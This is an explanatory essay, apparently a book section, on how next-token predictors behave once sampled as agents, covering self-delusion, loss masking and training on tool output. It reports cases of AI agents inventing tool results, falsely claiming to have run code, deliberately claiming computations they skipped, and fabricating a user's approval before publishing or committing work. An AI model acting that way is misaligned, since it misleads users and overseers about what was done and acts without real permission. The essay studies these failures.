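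Much real text falls between these cases. An interviewer may rewrite a question after hearing the answer, and a memoirist puts quotation marks around a conversation reconstructed thirty years later. The remembered words come partly from the original speaker and partly from the memoirist, who wants the story to make sense. A model cannot infer from the quotation marks how much each person contributed.

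## What happens when a prediction is sampled and used as an action

During training, a prediction has no effect beyond its score. Suppose a language model gives `rm access.log`, a command that deletes the file `access.log`, a probability of 5% at some point in the blogger's post. Training adjusts that probability to fit what the blogger typed, and no file is deleted. When developers use the same model as an agent, a program samples from those probabilities and runs the result on a computer, so about one run in 20 deletes the log.

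The probabilities can be the same in both cases. A person could read them as a forecast, or choose the move that best counters the predicted one, as the rock-paper-scissors player did. A prediction becomes an action only because somebody sets up a program to sample from it and treats the sample as something the model said or did.

### Observations turned into behaviour

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". Pretraining shows the model that the next letter is "a" and adjusts it to be more likely to output "a" in the same context. Byrnes argues that nothing like this happens in people. Someone watching another person predicts what they will see and hear, but acts by sending commands to their own muscles, and there is no simple way to convert those predictions into commands. In his account, people copy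 each other only because they want to. Someone becomes more likely to try skateboarding after seeing a person they admire take it up, and less likely after seeing a person they despise do so, though they may predict both skateboarders equally well.

In another of Byrnes's examples, an onlooker sees a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and then get ice cream. The onlooker learns what queueing leads to, but has a reason to join only if they already want ice cream or want to fit in. A base model that has learned to predict Ahmed's next action produces that action when sampled, without needing any such reason.

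The contrast is even clearer for text that no person chose. Someone who has watched a computer print thousands of line counts can guess what the next one will look like but does not start printing them, whereas a base model does. Byrnes mentions data dumps and fiction as a reason to be cautious about calling language models imitators of humans, but the same mechanism applies to those texts.

Byrnes estimates that imitation explains 99% of why a current model produces a competent output, and illustrates this with guessed numbers. A model's chance of writing a correct proof might rise from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% in pretraining, and then to 30% in post-training. With these numbers, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits of improvement, or 95%. But an untrained network outputs random tokens, so many of those bits come from learning to write sentences at all. The calculation is therefore weak evidence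 about where the mathematical skill comes from.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show that sampling from a perfect predictor can lead to false conclusions. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box. A model trains on many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

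Write $\theta$ for the number of the box with the prize and $a$ for the number of the box opened. Before the expert acts, the model can only average over the two arrangements:

$$P(a=1) = \sum_\theta P(a=1 \mid \theta)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

Once the expert has opened box 1, Bayes' rule shows where the prize is:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12} = 1$$

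So $P(\text{prize} \mid a=1) = 1$. This prediction is correct, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

When the model chooses, it samples a box from its own prediction, say box 1, and the choice goes into the context just as the expert's did. The same calculation then gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in that box, and would have done the same had the model picked box 2. But the model picked at random, so half the time the box will contain a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion because the model treats its own action as evidence of the prize's location, which it never observed.

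The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written $do(a)$. This means that something set the value of $a$ without regard to $\theta$, so the choice carries no information about where the prize is. The model should keep its original probabilities for $\theta$:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a=1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

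More records of the expert would not help, because none of them contains a frog. A larger model would not help either, because this one already predicts the records perfectly. Compounding error is different because it starts with a departure from the demonstrator's behaviour.

If the model also writes what is in the box, its records match the expert's, with half reading "box 1, prize" and half "box 2, prize". Conditioning on its own earlier tokens keeps a model's text coherent. After a model of the weather diary has sampled "raining", it should go on to mention an umbrella. The error arises when real boxes or real weather determine what comes next, or when a reader takes the text as a report about them.

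### When failure increases confidence

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60% of the time and each other lever 10% of the time. Suppose a model of this expert does not know which lever is best, and it pulls lever 3 and wins nothing.

| How the model treats its own choice | Probability that lever 3 is best, at the start | After choosing it | After winning nothing |
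|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 20% | 20% | 8% |

A failed pull should count against lever 3, but in the first row it raises the probability the model assigns to that lever. Treating the choice as evidence multiplies the lever's odds relative to any other lever by six, while winning nothing divides them by only three, so each failed pull doubles them. In one simulated run, the model pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although lever 1 was best. The model settled on the best lever in one of the three runs that treated choices as evidence. In all three runs that treated them as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end. These six runs only illustrate the effect, which is explained by the doubling of the odds after each failed pull.

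As a general rule, a model should condition on whatever comes from outside and treat whatever it generated as an intervention. It can then learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the way the brain sends the senses a copy of each muscle command. Some researchers think this copy is why people cannot tickle themselves.

The two calculations agree if the context reveals everything that influenced both the expert's choice and the outcome, and they nearly agree if it reveals almost everything. For example, if the context gives the prize's location, the model's own choice adds no information about $\theta$. The right calculation also depends on the order of events. If a host sees which box the player opens and then puts the prize in it, opening box 1 does guarantee a prize. The records would look the same as before, so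 the model cannot learn from them alone which calculation to use.

### Training on the model's own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and then samples its own action, which takes effect. The expert, who knows the hidden situation, reveals what they would have done, and log loss scores the model's prediction against that answer. Training then removes the answer from the history, so later predictions depend only on the model's own actions and their actual results. Ordinary log loss trains the predictions of those results. Half of the model's choices now lead to frogs. The researchers prove that the ideal predictor under this training gives the intervention probabilities.

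This requires an expert who is present throughout and an environment that responds to the model's actions, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. If the expert in a record opened box 1 and the model samples box 2, the record does not show what was in box 2. Switching to a record in which the expert opened box 2 does not help, because in all of those the prize was in box 2. A chatbot would also have to learn two versions of every token, one as evidence and one as an intervention, because any token could come from either the user or the model. With a vocabulary of two tokens, this would raise the number of possible histories of length three from 8 to 64.

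Developers can instead train the model on the results of its own attempts. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, using a padlock made of 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same, and the last five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves, so a small transformer trained on their games learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches. When the model played, it predicted that the lock would open even though it didn't know the last five digits. The researchers measured this delusion as the divergence between the predicted and the true probability that the lock was open. Further training on the model's own games, with its failures labelled, reduced the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18.

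The model's accuracy at the game rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training could not provide the missing digits, but it taught the model not to treat its own moves as evidence that it had access to those digits.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about the model's *future* actions. A player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, so two thirds of all winners started with a heart. A model that continues records of wins will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, as if a random player were going to choose the remaining cards. But if the model started with a diamond, it would pick two more diamonds and win every time.

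Training the model on its own winning games also fixes this. The share of games it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of such training raised a model's average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model moved first. Neither experiment used a language model, but Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be part of how post-training helps chatbots.

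### Commands that no computer ran

When a base model continues the blogger's post with the command `wc -l access.log` and the output `31906 access.log`, the count isn't evidence about any file, because the model sampled it rather than running the command. The model still conditions on the count and may go on to explain what caused the 31,906 lines.

To use the model as an agent, the surrounding software, or harness, has to stop the text after the command, run the command, and insert the real result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied 13 agents that answered questions using simulated tools for calendars, weather and medical records. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. The share of runs in which an agent reported a tool's result without having run any tool ranged from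 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are lower bounds, because the rule used to detect such reports missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs with no executed call, the model wrote the call and the answer together instead of waiting for the tool's output. The interface makes a large difference. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its native tool-call format. Made-up results can also be hard to notice. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% when its answers were checked for words from a reference text, but 5.6% when they were checked against the tools' true outputs.

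Newer models do this less. In tests published in April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 500 requests to run code, read files or query databases when no such tool was connected. Earlier Claude models had often written both a tool call and an invented result. Mythos Preview usually said that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative, such as a command the user could run. A summary of the test charts, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, reports that it avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is unfair because Anthropic had picked prompts on which that model tended to fail. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task.

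Models also describe actions they never took. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running code. In one case, the model gave a user a number it said was prime, then attributed the error to a copying mistake when the number turned out not to be. Transluce suggested a possible cause, which was that the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context before each new turn. If so, when a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, the context contained the answer but not the steps behind it. The most likely continuation would then be a typical account of how someone would have found such an answer.

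### Writing the user's next message

A model that predicts documents can also predict the other speaker's words. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) and an earlier post, *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describe a case in which Dwyer asked Anthropic's coding agent to list the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent found five typos, then wrote that they were all intentional, added "Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied that Dwyer had written the message. Other users reported similar cases. In one, the agent asked whether it should commit its changes and treated its own question as approval. In another, from *Edward James Young's Shortform*, the agent invented a user message that began "Yes, please commit", and dropped the matter when the user said they had not typed it.

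Dwyer at first blamed the harness for labelling the model's text as the user's. Others then reported the same problem with different interfaces and models, often in conversations near the maximum length. These anecdotes show that the problem occurs, but not how often. Whichever component causes it, the consequence is the same as with the boxes. In the context, a message the model wrote looks like one from the user, which would be good evidence of what the user wants, when it is actually no evidence of that. Young worries that a model could come to use such messages to give itself permission to cheat, so that cheating would no longer conflict with following instructions.

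### Ignorance, guessing and self-delusion

An invented answer is self-delusion only if the model then treats it as evidence. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and samples the name "Maxwell". Suppose it gave Maxwell a probability of 20% beforehand. That uncertainty is ignorance, and there is nothing wrong with it. But if the model then writes as though Maxwell were 90% likely to be the author, it is deluding itself, because the increase came from its own guess.

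Rewards can also produce the same sentence. If graders give credit for a correct name and none for "I don't know", guessing scores better on average, and a model may learn to name Maxwell while still representing the answer as doubtful. Some models even write in their reasoning that they are making something up. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, difficult computations to carry out exactly as written. It often wrote that it had done so, while its reasoning frequently showed that the deception was deliberate. A model that writes in its reasoning that it has not run the algorithm has not mistaken its own text for a result.

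To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to measure a model's probability for a fact before and after it writes its guess. None of the reports of invented tool results and messages includes these measurements. Gurram's finding that calls and answers came in a single piece of text fits well with the account of sampling past an observation. The o3 cases could also involve reward-trained guessing, since OpenAI trained that model heavily with rewards.

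### Context, tools and further training

Self-delusion should decrease when the context contains what the model would otherwise have to guess. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, ran a related experiment, although it tests how models report failures and not self-delusion directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a value that only a tool could supply, such as a bank balance, and made it call the tool, which always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either stated a value the reply did not support or gave a false reason for declining. This never happened when the tool returned "error", but it happened in 45.3% of cases when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out.

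The information was in the context both times, but in the second case the model had to infer that the call had failed. Adding an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. This works because a model conditions on its own tokens, so after writing "FAILED" it is unlikely to give a bank balance. Conditioning is harmless here because the model can base its choice of "OK" or "FAILED" on a reply it has seen, like a player who knows where the prize is.

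Real tools help only if the model calls them and uses the reply. In a small trial by Gurram, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, the harness secretly changed one detail of the first call, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. When the altered call ran without an error message, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26% to 71%. The tool's reply was real, but agents seldom noticed that it didn't match their request and called the tool again.

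Further training can remove the delusion if what the model learns depends on what really happened. The padlock model improved because its training data recorded failed attempts as failures. If a grader sees only the final answer and cannot tell whether any code ran, a convincing invented output gets the same reward as a real one. Such training would make invented results more common whenever inventing them is easier than running the tool. Anthropic's newer models invent fewer tool results, but its system cards do not show which part of the training caused this.

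## Choosing which tokens to learn from in chat and agent training

In pretraining, every token of a document counts towards the loss. In post-training, developers usually count only the tokens they want the finished assistant or agent to produce. They record this choice in a loss mask, a list with a 1 for each token that counts and a 0 for each of the others.

Suppose a user asks an assistant how long a log file is. The assistant runs a command, the computer returns the output, and the assistant answers.

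| Part of the record | What produced it | Mask in pretraining | Usual mask in agent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the length of the log | The user | 1 | 0 |
| The command `wc -l access.log` | The assistant | 1 | 1 |
| The output `48213 access.log` | The program `wc` | 1 | 0 |
| A sentence giving the number of lines | The assistant | 1 | 1 |

Write $m_t$ for the mask at token $t$ and $Q$ for the model's probabilities. Training then minimises the average loss over the tokens marked 1:

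$$\frac{\sum_t m_t \log_2 \frac{1}{Q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}}{\sum_t m_t}$$

In the earlier example, the model's loss is 4.3 bits on the command and 16.5 bits on the output. The usual agent mask removes the 16.5 bits from the loss, but the output stays in the context, so the model can still learn to copy 48213 into its answer.

This mask makes next-token prediction much more like behavioural cloning in the flight simulator, because the model learns only the assistant's actions and a real computer supplies the output.

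Ordinary chat training may include no tool output, and the loss mask usually selects only the assistant's tokens. Swapping the mask's zeros and ones would train a model of users from the same conversations. The developer therefore chooses which speaker the model learns to imitate at this stage.

Mistakes in the mask can be hard to notice. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's guide, Verma (2026) reports that the template that formats Qwen3.5's conversations lacks the markers a common training library uses to find the assistant's words. Some versions of the library stop with an error. Others mark every token 0, so the model learns nothing, but the run continues and the loss curve can look plausible.

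### Why developers leave out tool output

Verma gives the standard rule as "never train on tokens the model didn't write". This has to mean that a model should learn only from the kind of tokens it will write when people use it. Taken literally, the rule would forbid learning from anyone else's demonstrations, yet Verma's own web agent begins by learning from sessions that Anthropic's Claude produced.

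The rule makes most sense when training uses rewards. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times, then makes the tokens in attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. Suppose an attempt fails after `wc` prints 48213. Without a mask, the update would make 48213 less likely after that command, even though the file had 48,213 lines.

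Log loss doesn't have this problem, because it always raises the probability of what the computer printed. Verma's argument against using it on tool output is that it teaches a model to hallucinate its environment. A web agent might invent the contents of a page or a confirmation screen instead of calling the tool, even though its training loss fell smoothly. This is a reasonable worry, given how often agents have reported results from tools they never ran. But a base model can already write plausible output, and an agent can learn to predict what a terminal will print and also learn to stop instead of writing the output itself. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on tool output makes agents invent more of it.

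Whether to train on a tool's output also depends on the kind of output. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by querying databases, and masked the rows the queries returned. They wanted the model to learn when and how to inspect a database rather than memorise what particular databases contain. The question and the query seldom determine those contents. An error message after a mistyped command is much more predictable, and knowing what causes it is useful on other computers.

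### Learning from the terminal's output as well

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested the usual mask using 50,000 recorded sessions in which the model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked at a terminal. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained two copies each of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on these sessions. One copy had the usual mask, and the other also learned from every token of terminal output. The rest of the training was the same, including a later round of GRPO that rewarded solved tasks and did not train on terminal output.

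They measured success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks, giving each model 16 attempts per task:

| Training | 4B, one attempt | 4B, any of 16 | 8B, one attempt | 8B, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.2% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Actions | 4.5% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| Actions and output | 4.4% | 18.0% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Actions, then rewards | 5.6% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |
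| Actions and output, then rewards | 7.2% | 19.1% | 11.0% | 27.0% |

Before training with rewards, learning to predict output made little difference to the smaller model and slightly lowered the larger model's scores. After training with rewards, it helped the smaller model throughout. The larger model was less reliable on a single attempt than the copy trained with the usual mask, but it solved 24 tasks at least once, compared with the copy's 21. On 225 code-editing tasks unlike those in training, learning to predict output raised single-attempt success from 9.7% to 13.9% for the smaller model and from 12.7% to 14.2% for the larger one. These are useful gains for a change that needs no extra data, but a difference of three tasks is small.

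The scores are also some evidence against Verma's worry that learning to predict output could make agents invent results instead of running commands. If it had, their success should have collapsed, and it did not. The evidence is indirect because an agent can invent an occasional result and still solve a task.

The copies differed most clearly in how well they predicted the terminal's output. On 300 held-out sessions, the copy trained only on actions predicted most of this output worse than the original model did, while the copy trained on both actions and output predicted it better, including error messages. So with the usual mask, which trains on actions alone, the model misses new knowledge of how terminals respond and also loses some of what it had already learned.

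Zhang and colleagues traced this loss through training. At first, changes to the network that improved its predictions of actions also improved its predictions of output. Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, the changes that improved one had become almost unrelated to those that improved the other. From then on, training only on actions no longer improved the model's predictions of output.

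They suggest that the copy trained on output did better over many attempts because it kept more variety in the details of its commands, such as options and file paths. One task required starting a virtual machine with more memory than the default, and the successful agent tried 128, then 512, then 1024 megabytes. Randomness alone does not explain the advantage, because raising the other copy's sampling temperature to match the variety did not close the gap.

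### Whether the output has to be the right one

The same researchers replaced each reply in the sessions with one from a different session, and single-attempt success for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 7.9% to 3.7%. When they used unrelated server logs instead, success stayed at 7.9%. Training on output alone, with no loss on actions, produced an agent that solved nothing.

The first result may be weaker evidence than it seems that learning true consequences helps an agent, because in ordinary training a reply is also part of the context for the next command. If that was so here, a model trained on swapped replies also learned to ignore what the terminal had just printed when choosing commands. The trained agent behaved that way, repeating the same command after 76% of errors. The server logs were presumably easier to recognise as irrelevant and ignore.

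These controls were run before the round of rewards, when even correct output gave no advantage over the usual mask. They show that confusing replies can do harm, but not that knowledge of the terminal caused the later gains.

### Adding a prediction loss to reward training

A developer can also train on output during the reward stage. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, applied GRPO to the agent's own commands and ordinary log loss to the replies, with a weight of 0.05:

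$$\text{total loss} = \text{GRPO loss on commands} + 0.05 \times \text{log loss on replies}$$

With this combination, a failed attempt still raises the probability of the true reply, which avoids the fault that makes an unmasked reward update unsound. It also lets the model learn from failures. Often fewer than 15% of the 8-billion-parameter model's attempts solved their task, and GRPO has nothing to compare when every attempt in a group fails.

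On Terminal-Bench 2.0, single-attempt success rose from 2.70% with GRPO alone to 5.17% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 5.17% to 10.79% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The 14-billion-parameter model also got better at predicting terminal output in sessions that a larger model had produced. Its loss fell from 0.24 to 0.07 nats per token on tasks like those in training, while GRPO alone hardly changed it.

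The gain nearly disappeared when the model had already learned from about 15,000 expert sessions, with its score rising only from 7.64% to 7.87%. Zhang and colleagues tried the same method on their own models, with less favourable results. When they started from the 8-billion-parameter copy trained on actions, adding the prediction loss lowered single-attempt success from 12.3% to 9.6% but raised success over 16 attempts from 23.6% to 25.8%. Predicting replies may therefore help most when a model has few good demonstrations to learn from.

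The weight on the prediction loss also matters. Shrivastava and colleagues found that with a weight of 0.2, training could collapse into sessions whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. An agent produces its own training data, so a low prediction loss can mean either that it has learned how the terminal behaves or that it is taking actions with easily predicted output. A model trained to predict finished documents can't lower its loss by making the text easier to predict, because it cannot change the documents.

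### A mask on the commands that look

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave a 0 to turns in which the agent only ran commands to inspect the computer, such as `ls` to list files or `cat` to read one. They call this "observation masking" and report that it sharply weakened their agents. The masked turns are actions in the terms used here, so this result isn't further evidence for training on terminal output. The computer's replies stayed in the context throughout.

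With the inspection turns masked, Terminal-Bench success fell from 20.6% to 13.8% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 10.5% to 3.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Part of this drop could come from training on fewer turns per session, 4.4 instead of 7.3. To control for this, the researchers masked equal numbers of turns in different ways on the larger model. Success was about 17% when they masked inspections of files that the agent went on to use, and 19.1% when they masked randomly chosen inspection turns. The study shows that an agent has to learn to make inspections, which is different from learning to predict what they will return.

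Their other main finding is that a stronger model can be a worse one to imitate. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.4% of the benchmark's tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 39.3%. But when the researchers trained 32-billion-parameter models on each one's successful sessions from the same 8,100 tasks, DeepSeek's student scored 20.6% and Claude's scored 15.5%. Claude had inspected the relevant files before only 2.5% of its actions, compared with 13.4% for DeepSeek. When the researchers told Claude to inspect files first, a student trained on its new sessions scored 19.5%.

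This resembles the corridor example, where the teacher walked straight to a goal that the learner could not see. An expert who can guess what a file contains may skip reading it, and a student that copies the expert's commands will skip it too, though it may not be able to guess the contents. Yang and colleagues did not measure what Claude knew in advance, so this is only one possible explanation.

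### Rewarding a prediction instead of scoring its probability

Some developers train agents to predict consequences without using log loss on the real reply. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a model reads the history and the latest action, then writes out some reasoning and a prediction of what will happen. A separate program turns the predicted and real replies into lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. The model receives a reward of 1 if the similarity is high enough and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the model using these rewards.

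Log loss raises the probability of each token in the real reply. A prediction reward instead raises or lowers the probability of text the model wrote, including its reasoning, and uses the real reply only to score it. This trains the model to predict the world without breaking the rule against training on tokens it did not write.

Log loss and a prediction reward also have different ideal answers. In the weather diary example, suppose that "raining" and "dry" are too different to count as a match. Samples from the model with the lowest log loss match the diary on 58% of days. A model that always writes "dry" matches on 70% of days and so earns more reward, but its log loss would be infinite the first time the diary says "raining". A prediction reward favours the most likely single guess, and the model gets no credit for knowing how uncertain that guess is. The reward can also miss details.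 If the program counts `48213 access.log` and `31906 access.log` as similar enough, either one earns the full reward.

There is no agreed alternative to this measure of a good prediction. Li and colleagues describe rewards that compare the wording of the predicted and real replies, and others that depend on whether both replies would lead a fixed agent to take the same next action. The second kind would not penalize an error about the weather if it did not change the agent's next action.

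*Reinforcement World Model Learning* compared prediction rewards with log loss on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it away. The untrained model succeeded 13.0% of the time. Training with prediction rewards raised this to 32.6%, without any reward for finishing tasks, while training with log loss on the same game replies lowered it to 2.8%. However, the log-loss version trained only on replies, with no actions or reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' agent also solved nothing after training on output alone. The comparison shows that training only on the game's replies can make an agent much worse, but it doesn't show how log loss on replies would have done alongside a loss on actions.

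### An audit with false and random rewards

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, asked where the gains from prediction rewards come from. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in three ways on 20,000 actions from ALFWorld. They rewarded the first version for matching the true reply to an action, the second for matching a real reply to a different action, and the third according to a coin flip.

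They then tested the models on household tasks, with and without a list of the actions allowed at each step. Another language model judged how often each version's predictions were correct.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success with listed actions | Success without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True replies | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched replies | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
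| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

The success rates are for single attempts. When the actions were listed, training on true replies raised the success rate by about 26 percentage points. Mismatched replies produced 89% of that gain, even though they made the model's predictions much worse than before training. Random rewards produced 73% of the gain. Without the list, both led to higher success rates than true replies. Over 64 attempts with the list, the model trained on random rewards solved the most tasks, 87.2% compared with 83.9% for true replies.

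Learning true consequences did have some value. It gave the best single-attempt success when actions were listed and was also best in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments. There it raised the share of correct predictions from 36.7% to 71.7%, but success only from 0.7% to 1.7%. Random rewards raised success to 1.3%.

The untrained model was bad at basic parts of the job. With listed actions, it failed to carry out any valid action on 63% of its steps and spent a quarter of its steps repeating itself in loops. All three kinds of training, including the one that used coin flips, greatly reduced these failures, and the trained models more often compared actions before choosing one. A coin flip favours no answer on average, so the improvement from coin-flip training must come from something else in the training procedure, or from chance changes that happened to help. Che and colleagues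 calculated their uncertainty by resampling tasks, which does not capture how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

Another test shows that the rewards were not all noise. Shuffling the scores from the true-reply version among the predictions for the same action lowered success with listed actions from 37.3% to 28.4%. Doing the same with the mismatched version lowered success from 34.6% to 31.7%, although it made the model's predictions more accurate. Even matching the wrong reply may teach the model something useful, perhaps how replies in the game are usually worded.

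### Does predicting the world help an agent act?

The audit is strong evidence that most of the benefit of prediction rewards did not depend on learning what actions do, at least for small models that start out making mistakes with the game's format. This conclusion does not carry over directly to log loss. In Zhang and colleagues' log-loss experiment, replies from the wrong session halved an agent's success, whereas in the audit the drop was less than three points. Log loss trains the model to produce the wrong reply word for word, while a prediction reward only selects among outputs the model has already generated.

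Still, the audit raises the possibility, for both, that training improves an agent's predictions and its actions without the better predictions causing the better actions. The earlier experiments with Meta's Code World Model support this doubt, since training on records of program runs greatly improved its predictions of program output without helping it fix bugs. One could test this directly by repeating the reward stage with a loss on output from the wrong commands, while keeping the true output in the context so that the agent could still react to it. If the agent improved just as much, knowledge of the terminal would not be the cause.

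The best current argument for predicting output as well as actions is that it preserves an ability that action-only training weakens, and that it sometimes helps small agents, mostly when they get many attempts or have few demonstrations. The argument for predicting output instead of actions is weak, because an agent that knows what each command would do still has to choose one.

The benchmarks may also understate the value of foresight. An agent in a disposable container can run a command to find out what it does, and if the command fails, the agent loses only a few steps. Knowing the result in advance matters much more before running `rm access.log` on a server with no backup, but a test that counts solved tasks gives almost no credit for that foresight.

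## What imitation can mean for a model of documents

A developer uses a loss mask to choose whose tokens an agent learns to produce. People can still disagree about whether the resulting model imitates anyone, because they use "imitate" to mean at least five different things.

| Sense | What it requires | In the weather diary |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the output | The model's text has the same distribution as the source's | Writing "raining" on 30% of days |
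| Making the same choices | Given what the author knew, the model writes what the author would have written | Writing "raining" when told that it is raining |
| Sharing the process | The model reaches the words by the same steps | Forming a view of the weather and putting it into a word |
| Sharing the aims | The model tries to achieve what the author was trying to achieve | Keeping an accurate record |
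| Playing a part | The model writes what some person would write, without having to think as that person does or want the same things | Keeping the diary of an invented person in a rainy town |

A model can do one of these without the others. The diarist who rolls a die matches the output of the diarist at the window, but would still write "raining" three days in ten during a drought. A calculator and a schoolchild both get 2821 for 217 × 13, but they use different processes. Two diarists can write the same words every morning for different purposes.

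It is hard to test whether a model makes the same choices as an author, because the model rarely has the information the author had. A tester has to put that information into the context, for example by starting each entry with a weather report.

### Copying the movement, the result or the method

Michael Tomasello and colleagues, psychologists who study how apes and children learn from others, similarly distinguished mimicry, emulation and imitation. Suppose a child watches a woman open a box by sliding back a bolt. A child who mimics her makes the sliding movement without understanding what it is for. A child who emulates her gets the box open some other way, perhaps by prising up the lid. A child who imitates her, in this strict sense, understands that she wants the box open and copies her way of opening it.

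By this standard, log loss rewards mimicry, because only the writer's exact words count. Training with rewards for solved tasks is closer to emulation, because any method that solves the task earns the reward. But these labels describe only what training rewards. To predict people's exact words, a network may still have to learn a good deal about their goals.

*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), by Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, uses "imitation" more broadly, to mean extracting knowledge that already exists in other people's minds, and contrasts it with innovation. Yiu and colleagues regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print, libraries and internet search. Imitation in this sense depends on where a model's knowledge comes from, so a model that has learned grammar from text has imitated people even if its internal workings are nothing like theirs.

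The definition fits most of what people write, but not computer output such as `48213 access.log`. Nobody had that number in mind before the computer printed it. A model that learns how servers behave from their logs has extracted knowledge from records of machines, which is neither imitation of other minds nor innovation.

A literature can also contain knowledge that no single author has put together. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) mentions that researchers extracted latent knowledge about materials science from a very simple language model that only represents words as lists of numbers. The paper also says that taking part in human culture requires more than finding something new. A model would have to "lock in" its innovation by recognising and explaining how it goes beyond earlier solutions. Claude's proof that VP and VNP differ shows that models can now innovate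 in mathematics, at least after reward training.

### The blogger's page again

A model matches the text on the blogger's page to the extent that its probabilities are right. This sense of imitation applies to every character on the page, while the other four apply unevenly.

| Span | Making the same choices | Sharing the process | Sharing the aims | Playing a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blogger's sentences and command | Possible where the text shows what the blogger knew | Possible in part | Wanting the fault found, or the story told | The blogger |
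| Ruth's e-mail | Possible where the text shows what Ruth saw | Possible in part | Wanting the blogger's help | Ruth |
| `48213 access.log` | Takes the file itself | Counting line endings | `wc` has none | No one to play |
| The rows of error counts | Takes the log, and the blogger's headings | Tallying the errors | The script has none | No one to play |
| `Page 2 of 3` | Takes the whole post and the page length | Dividing the post into pages | The software has none | No one to play |

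In the last three rows, "choice" can at most mean giving the output that the program would give with the same input, which already stretches the word. Aims and parts don't apply to those rows at all. So the claim that a model imitates the author of this page is true of some spans, in some senses, and the claim that it role-plays is just as hard to apply to the footer.

The clearest evidence that a model can follow the same process that generates a text comes from one of the rows that doesn't involve a person. When Meta's Code World Model writes out a short program's variables line by line, it goes through the program's steps in the same order as the program and seldom makes a mistake. No experiment has compared a model's steps with a blogger's in this way, because nobody has a record of the blogger's steps.

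### An actor, a parrot and a weather model

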